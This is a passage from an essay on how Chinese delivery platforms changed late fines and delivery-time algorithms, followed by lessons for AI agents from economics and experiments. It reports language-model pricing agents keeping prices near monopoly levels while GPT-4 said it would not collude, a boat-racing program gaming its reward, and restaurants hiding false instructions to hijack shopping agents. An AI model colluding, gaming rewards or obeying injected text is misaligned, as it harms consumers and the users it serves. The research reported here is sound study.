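Meituan began replacing late fines for its full-time couriers in 2022. In December 2024 it started a trial in the city of Quanzhou for couriers who choose their own jobs, deducting points for late deliveries and adding them for punctual ones. According to *骑手超时罚款退场！* (Zhao, 2026), couriers who lose too many points under the resulting scheme must take training or stop accepting orders for a time. Taobao Flash Sale uses a similar score. Meituan says its scheme covered the whole country in 2025, and by November 2026 both companies had abolished late fines.

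Points remove the immediate loss from a single late order, which matters most to a courier waiting at a red light. But couriers still have reasons to hurry, because a suspended courier earns nothing from that platform and Taobao Flash Sale pays extra to couriers with high scores. Couriers may therefore still finish early to protect their scores, and their records may still shorten later estimates.

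Other changes gave couriers more time. Platforms have begun to show customers a range of arrival times instead of a single one, according to *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. In Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), a courier in Tianjin said that orders which normally had 30 minutes got about 50 in heavy rain. In June 2026 Meituan also promised to explore adding time automatically for difficult deliveries, according to National Business Daily's *美团：将持续优化计价、时长预估、路径规范等算法* (2026).

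Platforms have tried two ways of allowing for red lights. The first, which Meituan described in June 2026, adds time based on the average stop at each junction (Yunfei, 2026, *美团推进算法治理优化*). If that average comes from couriers' own trips, it could repeat the original mistake. Suppose a lawful stop takes 60 seconds but half of couriers run the light. The average stop is then 30 seconds, so couriers who obey the law get 30 seconds too little. The second method, which began in parts of Suzhou in late July, records how long each courier waits and adds that time back, so couriers who run the light get no extra time. Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD, a newer rival, have promised to try it in parts of Beijing.

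Meituan now reminds couriers to rest after eight hours with orders in hand and logs them off after twelve. That limit is longer than a typical working day in a Guangzhou survey cited by Xu and colleagues, where the median courier worked 63 hours a week, or ten and a half hours a day over six days. Time spent waiting without an order does not count toward the limit, and a courier who reaches it could switch to another app.

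The company also says it paid 70 million yuan in safety rewards in 2025, through nearly 1.28 million awards averaging about 55 yuan each. It reports that couriers' waits fell by 18% per order at restaurants that tried a free device for tracking when food is ready. Shorter waits at restaurants give couriers more time without making customers wait longer.

### Bargaining over the algorithm

The government has also tried to give couriers a say in the rules. Guidelines made public in April 2026 require platforms to hear from unions and worker representatives when they change order allocation, pay or delivery-time estimates. Meituan says it has published 11 rounds of explanations of its algorithms. In November, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the official union body, announced that 18 delivery, freight and ride-hailing platforms had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers.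 DiDi's agreement includes the local hourly minimum wage.

An industry-wide agreement reduces the risk that the first company to give couriers more time will lose business. Zhao reports that earlier reforms were mostly voluntary trials that varied widely between companies and cities. The federation plans a second round of talks in individual cities and a system to monitor compliance. Much depends on whether it presses companies that fall short. In the title of its 2023 report, China Labour Bulletin accused the official unions of going through the motions.

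### Have accidents or pay changed?

The most direct results come from cities that tried ending late fines. The share of late orders rose by only about 0.8%, while complaints fell by 12%, according to China Ningbo Net's *算法治理落地！* (2026). The report does not give a source for these figures or say whether 0.8% means percentage points. If they are right, the fines may have made deliveries only a little more punctual, at considerable risk to couriers. But couriers may also have kept hurrying after the fines ended to avoid losing points.

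Couriers' accounts are mixed. One told the site that he no longer panicked at red lights. Another said the end of fines made little difference to him because he was usually on time, and that he would prefer another five or ten minutes per order.

These results don't cover accidents or pay. Couriers who used to be fined should earn more, unless the platforms have offset the gain by lowering fees or bonuses, as American delivery apps did by making tips harder to give. Independent evidence on safety is also limited. Xu and colleagues, whose search ended in March 2026, found few studies that followed couriers over time or tested a change in the rules.

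China's new injury insurance could supply some of the missing evidence. It links each claim to a platform order, and by the end of July 2026 it had enrolled 34.59 million people. Because Meituan ended fines in some cities before others, researchers could compare injury claims per million orders before and after the change, though they would need police records to count injured pedestrians.

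## What carries over to AI agents

Meituan's software learned from couriers who were already hurrying because of its deadlines. Any AI agent that sets prices, hands out work or negotiates can run into the same problem, because it learns from how people respond to it. Three bodies of theory, all developed outside ride-hailing, describe parts of the problem. Researchers have also begun to test agents built on language models in small artificial markets.

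### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. They write D(θ) for the data that people generate once a company is using model θ. Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining the model on recent records. If this process settles, it settles at a stable point, which need not be the best one:

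θ is stable if error(θ on D(θ)) ≤ error(θ′ on D(θ)) for every other model θ′;
θ is optimal if error(θ on D(θ)) ≤ error(θ′ on D(θ′)) for every other model θ′.

The test for stability compares models on the same fixed data, while the test for optimality compares them on the data each would have produced.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the example works equally well with drivers. Suppose a platform predicts how often two equal groups of drivers will accept offers, and sends better offers to the group with the higher forecast. With identical offers, one group would accept 70% and the other 30%. Each percentage point of forecast above 50% raises actual acceptance by 0.2 points, and each point below lowers it by 0.2. Forecasts of 70% and 30% therefore produce acceptance rates of 74% and 26%. As the platform keeps retraining on the results, the forecasts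 soon settle at 75% and 25%.

| | Forecasts | Actual acceptance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for everyone | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% | 0.250 |
| Stable point | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal point | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

At the stable point the forecasts are exactly right, so the platform has no reason to change them. The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated, but its average error is lower because they push the groups of drivers further apart, which makes each driver's answer easier to predict. The worst forecast by either standard is the one that treats all drivers alike.

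Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a point close to the optimum if people respond only mildly to changes in the model and the error measure is well behaved. Without those conditions there are few guarantees. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the worst available model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there may be no stable point when a decision depends on whether a forecast crosses a threshold. For instance, a platform might pay a bonus whenever it forecasts a shortage of drivers. If the bonus always prevents the shortage, and one always occurs without the bonus, every forecast is wrong.

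The shrinking delivery deadlines in China fit this theory well. They would reach a stable point once couriers could no longer finish early. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a model as stable when the data it induces cannot show that it is suboptimal. No one could tell from delivery times alone that couriers were running red lights. The optimal model would be no safer, because its error measure also leaves out injuries.

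The theory fits less well over time because Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data. But couriers learn shortcuts and customers get used to fast deliveries, so restoring the 2016 deadlines would not restore the 2016 market.

The same loop can arise when an AI agent plans staff rotas from past completion times or bargains based on what people accepted before. This can happen without retraining, because many agents keep notes on earlier results and consult them before the next decision.

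### One agent working for several people

An assistance game models an agent that works for a person without knowing what they want, and learns it by watching what they do. When the agent serves only one person, that person has every reason to be clear. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, which means each person gains by misleading it about what they want.

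Suppose a dispatch system infers three drivers' pickup limits from their behaviour and uses the average as the longest pickup it will offer. One driver accepts pickups of up to 10 minutes and another up to 12. The third would like the system's limit to be 8 minutes. If this driver honestly accepts pickups of up to 8 minutes, the average is 10. If the driver refuses everything over 2 minutes, the average is (2 + 10 + 12) / 3 = 8, which is what the driver wanted. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration of this kind against a common family of learning methods.

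A better averaging rule would not solve the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply Allan Gibbard's 1978 proof that, when people may have any preferences, honesty is always everyone's best strategy only if the procedure chooses between two outcomes, lets one person decide, or picks at random among such procedures.

To exaggerate, however, the third driver has to turn down three-minute pickups that would have been worth taking. Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty becomes the best strategy once people care enough about the direct results of their own actions. In an example with three voters and three options, manipulation is possible under a third of possible preferences when a vote has no direct consequence for the voter. The share falls to a ninth when voters care as much about the direct consequence of their own vote as about the outcome.

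Coordinated log-offs at Reagan National Airport are a good test of the theory. Drivers lost very little by going offline for a minute or two and could gain a surge of $10 or more, so the theory correctly predicts that they would mislead the software. It also explains why freezing drivers out for 15 minutes might work, since they would lose 15 minutes of possible fares by sending a false signal. But the model covers one person misleading the agent while the others carry on as before. In the earlier example with ten drivers, a driver who logged off alone earned nothing, and drivers profited only when they logged off as a group.

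Payments also make false signals less of a problem. Gibbard's theorem applies to decisions made without payments, and the prices Ma and colleagues designed can make accepting every trip a driver's best choice as long as other drivers do the same. An AI agent that allocates hospital shifts or school places usually can't pay people to be honest, so the findings on false signals probably apply more strongly to it than to Uber.

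Even when people answer honestly, the agent still has to choose whose wishes count for more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that a coherent measure of social welfare cannot rest only on what individuals say is good for them. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and some people will disagree with it.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

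Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compare an AI system's objective to a contract. A complete contract would set the reward for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts never do. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete but doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts have gaps because people fail to foresee events, find it too costly to write everything down, or know that a court could not verify what happened. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more.

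Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that objectives for AI have gaps for much the same reasons as human contracts, and call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a boat-racing program for points, and it circled around targets collecting points and never finished the race. When a human contract has a gap, law and custom help to fill it. For example, a carrier who knows nothing about peas still knows not to deliver rotten ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can draw on such unwritten rules.

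New York's pay formula had a gap of this kind, and Uber and Lyft exploited it by locking drivers out of their apps. In 2025 the city closed part of the gap, much as parties to a contract renegotiate after a dispute.

The lockouts also show a weakness in the comparison. Uber and Lyft had done the same thing in 2019, so the city had seen the gap years before it acted. The companies understood what the city wanted but had their own interests, whereas the boat had only the objective its designers gave it. For AI agents, the theory is most useful when the owner would want to correct the gap after discovering it, and less useful when the owner profits from the gap.

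### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language-model agents set prices for competing firms. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. Each agent's instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor being software. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Each run lasted 300 rounds. With a unit cost of 1, ordinary competition would give a price of 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92.

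The main experiment used GPT-4 and ran each of two sets of instructions 21 times. One set repeated that profit came first, and the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 under the instructions that mentioned undercutting. Under the other set, prices were higher and the agents earned close to monopoly profits. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make a price cut more tempting, left the average at 1.69.

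The agents' reasoning about avoiding price wars was part of the cause. When the researchers restarted a run from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. GPT-4 answered no when asked directly whether it would help a user collude, so a shopkeeper who checked in good faith would have been falsely reassured.

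Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, or 22% above the competitive level, so better models have not removed the problem. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a different form of the problem in markets with several products, where the agents divided the products between them.

How a company sets up its agents can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Older learning programs usually drive prices down almost to cost in such a market, though some need millions of rounds. Language-model agents that saw the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices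 high. Other agents saw only a summary and chose a range of prices, with probabilities, to use over the next 25 rounds. When two of these agents competed, prices fell towards the competitive level.

The two set-ups differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which feature caused the different results. Hiding the competitor's prices does not reliably keep prices down. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see its competitor's prices with one that could not, the agent that could see them sometimes held a high price while the other learned to stay just below it, and both prices remained above cost. They conclude that a regulator who examines only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of high prices.

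These agents held out for a higher price without the trust, or the view of one another's phones, that airport drivers needed. But the experiments had two sellers, which is more like Uber and Lyft setting fares in an American city than 150 drivers coordinating in a car park. The simulated markets also didn't allow new firms to enter. Free entry undid most of the gains that drivers made from higher fares, and it might undo some of the agents' gains too.

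### Simulated markets with agents on both sides

Microsoft researchers have built a market in which agents do the buying as well as the selling. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, ran it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, and paid for one of the offers. A customer might want two dishes and outdoor seating, and an order that lacked any of these was worthless:

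customer's gain = value of the order if everything fits − price paid.

The value was twice the average price of the items. For dishes that usually cost $20 together, a suitable restaurant charging $18 leaves the customer $22 better off. An unsuitable one charging $15 leaves them $15 worse off.

When given the three best matches for each request, agents using the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

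The agents also tended to take the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. A restaurant would gain more by answering quickly than by cooking better or charging less. Lyft's engineers deliberately weighed speed against match quality when they studied offering one job to several drivers, whereas the agents rewarded speed without anyone at Microsoft asking them to.

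With some of the weaker models, a restaurant could often collect all the payments by hiding a false instruction in its description, such as a warning that its competitors were under investigation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all such attempts.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The static market is a more lasting limitation. Restaurants did not learn to reply faster, and customers did not stop using poor agents. Most of the findings about ride-hailing result from this kind of adaptation, so the experiment shows what agents get wrong at first but not how people would exploit those mistakes over time.

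### Agents that advise drivers or act for them

AI agents have begun to reach gig work. In *Uber and gig workers’ rights group clash over AI agent pilot*, Gilbert (2026) reported in February that Uber planned to put an AI assistant in its app for American drivers. A British campaign group for gig workers called the development "damaging and disturbing".

An assistant from Uber could help drivers a lot, because the company knows where riders are waiting and where other drivers are heading, while a driver has only a heat map and guesswork. But a driver can't tell what the advice is meant to achieve. In the New York taxi simulation by Chaudhari and colleagues, drivers could earn less per ride when the instructions maximised completed rides instead of earnings. Both sets of instructions would have looked like sensible suggestions about where to go next. If an assistant advises a driver to accept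 a $7.50 job, accepting might be in the driver's interest, or the assistant might be trying to help a rider whom three other drivers have refused.

A driver could instead use an independent agent that watches several apps and accepts or refuses jobs by the driver's own rules. It would more clearly serve the driver, although this would be less clear if its developer took a commission from one platform. It would have less information than Uber, and its effect on everyone else is hard to predict. In the airport queue example, each refusal takes ten seconds, so a rider who cancels after two minutes gets through only 12 of the 150 drivers holding out for a better trip. If software refused in one second, the request would get through 120, which would help riders. But if the agent also found work on a second app, drivers would lose less by waiting, so more of them would hold out.

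Independent agents would also make collective refusals easier. Thousands of couriers could set the same $7 minimum, and the software would apply it to every offer, even on a slow evening. It should also make fewer of the mistakes that sometimes weakened groups in the experiments by Karan and colleagues. Couriers would gain bargaining power they now lack, though a competition authority might see couriers who share a minimum as a cartel.

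Riders could have agents too. Quotes for the same trip can differ by half, and an agent that compared Uber's and Lyft's quotes every time would put pressure on fares. However, the shopping agents in Microsoft's market mostly did not compare quotes.

### Choices for designers, and the case against each

Somebody has to decide whose welfare the objective counts. The evidence from dispatch supports counting everyone the agent affects, since people left out of the formula tend to lose out. In the example with two drivers and two riders, the shortest total pickup time cost one driver £15. One argument against a broad objective is that choosing the weights is a political judgement, which engineers have no special right to make. Another is that it gives people more to manipulate. A rule that equalises hourly income can reward drivers for refusing short trips, while a crude objective such as distance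 is hard to influence by complaining.

Some interests are safer as constraints than as part of the objective, because an optimiser can trade away anything in its objective for a large enough gain elsewhere. For example, delivery times should give couriers enough time to ride lawfully, however much customers would pay for speed. But companies also adjust to constraints, as they did to the pay floors in New York and Seattle. A designer who adds a constraint needs to consider which unconstrained quantity will change, and then measure it.

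Tests should last long enough for people to adapt. Drivers' hourly earnings took about eight weeks to settle after Uber changed its fares. An agent that affects who enters a market probably needs a trial of at least a few months, with whole cities or customer groups each on one version. But a long trial delays a good system or exposes people to a bad one, and the company may have replaced the model before the results arrive. Fish and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 about two years apart. As a compromise, the company could release the new system early but keep some places on the old one for a year to measure slow effects.

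Disclosure seems to have helped Lyft's drivers choose better trips, and pooled records helped Shipt's workers see who had lost from a new formula. But Uber pickups in California took longer while drivers could see the details of every trip. Pricing agents add a risk of collusion. The agents studied by Bichler and colleagues had a full history of competitors' prices when they kept prices high, and Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning that regulators may treat public details of a pricing algorithm as a form of tacit collusion. It would be better to tell each person how the agent reached a decision about them, and give regulators the rest, than to publish everything.

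People also need someone to appeal to when an agent gets a decision wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list having a third party fill the gaps in a contract as one way to deal with them, and an appeal body can do this for an AI's objective. It can recognise that a driver refused a trip because the street was dangerous, which an acceptance rate doesn't record. But nobody can review billions of dispatch decisions, and drivers with their own agents could file thousands of appeals. A slow remedy also does little for someone who has lost their income, and the Dutch case against Uber took six years. Appeals are therefore most useful for the few decisions with lasting effects, such as closing an account, and for complaints that a whole group is doing badly.

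### Where the comparison breaks down

A dispatch system only picks from a list of riders and drivers. It cannot persuade a driver, invent a new kind of offer or misread an email. Language-model agents can do all three, so ride-hailing doesn't show the full range of mistakes they can make. They may also avoid some of a dispatch system's mistakes, because an owner can tell them in plain words not to set deadlines that require dangerous riding, and they can ask when an instruction is unclear. It is uncertain how well this works, since two harmless-looking sentences in a prompt moved prices so much in the study by Fish and colleagues.

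Platforms also repeat the same decision millions of times under conditions they control, which is why researchers can measure the effects. An agent that negotiates one lease or one salary leaves no comparable record, so its owner may never learn what a different agent would have achieved.

The largest difference is that much of the harm on gig platforms seems to come from software doing what its owner wanted. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that engineers who design control systems usually take the objective as given. At Uber and Meituan, managers supplied it. Some of the damage was probably accidental, as when a map sent couriers the wrong way down a street. But in the simulation of Prague's taxi app, drivers lost three-quarters of their profit once the platform set both prices, even though the objective had no error and the platform used no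 personal data. The pricing agents that kept prices high were also following instructions to pursue long-run profit.

A more faithful agent would not help the people on the other side of such a bargain, and might leave them worse off. They would gain more from a rival platform to switch to, a legal minimum, or enough bargaining power to change what the company designs its software to do. Market power does not explain everything, though. DiDi's engineers tried versions of their dispatch system that completed more trips but lowered drivers' income, and the company chose the version that raised both.
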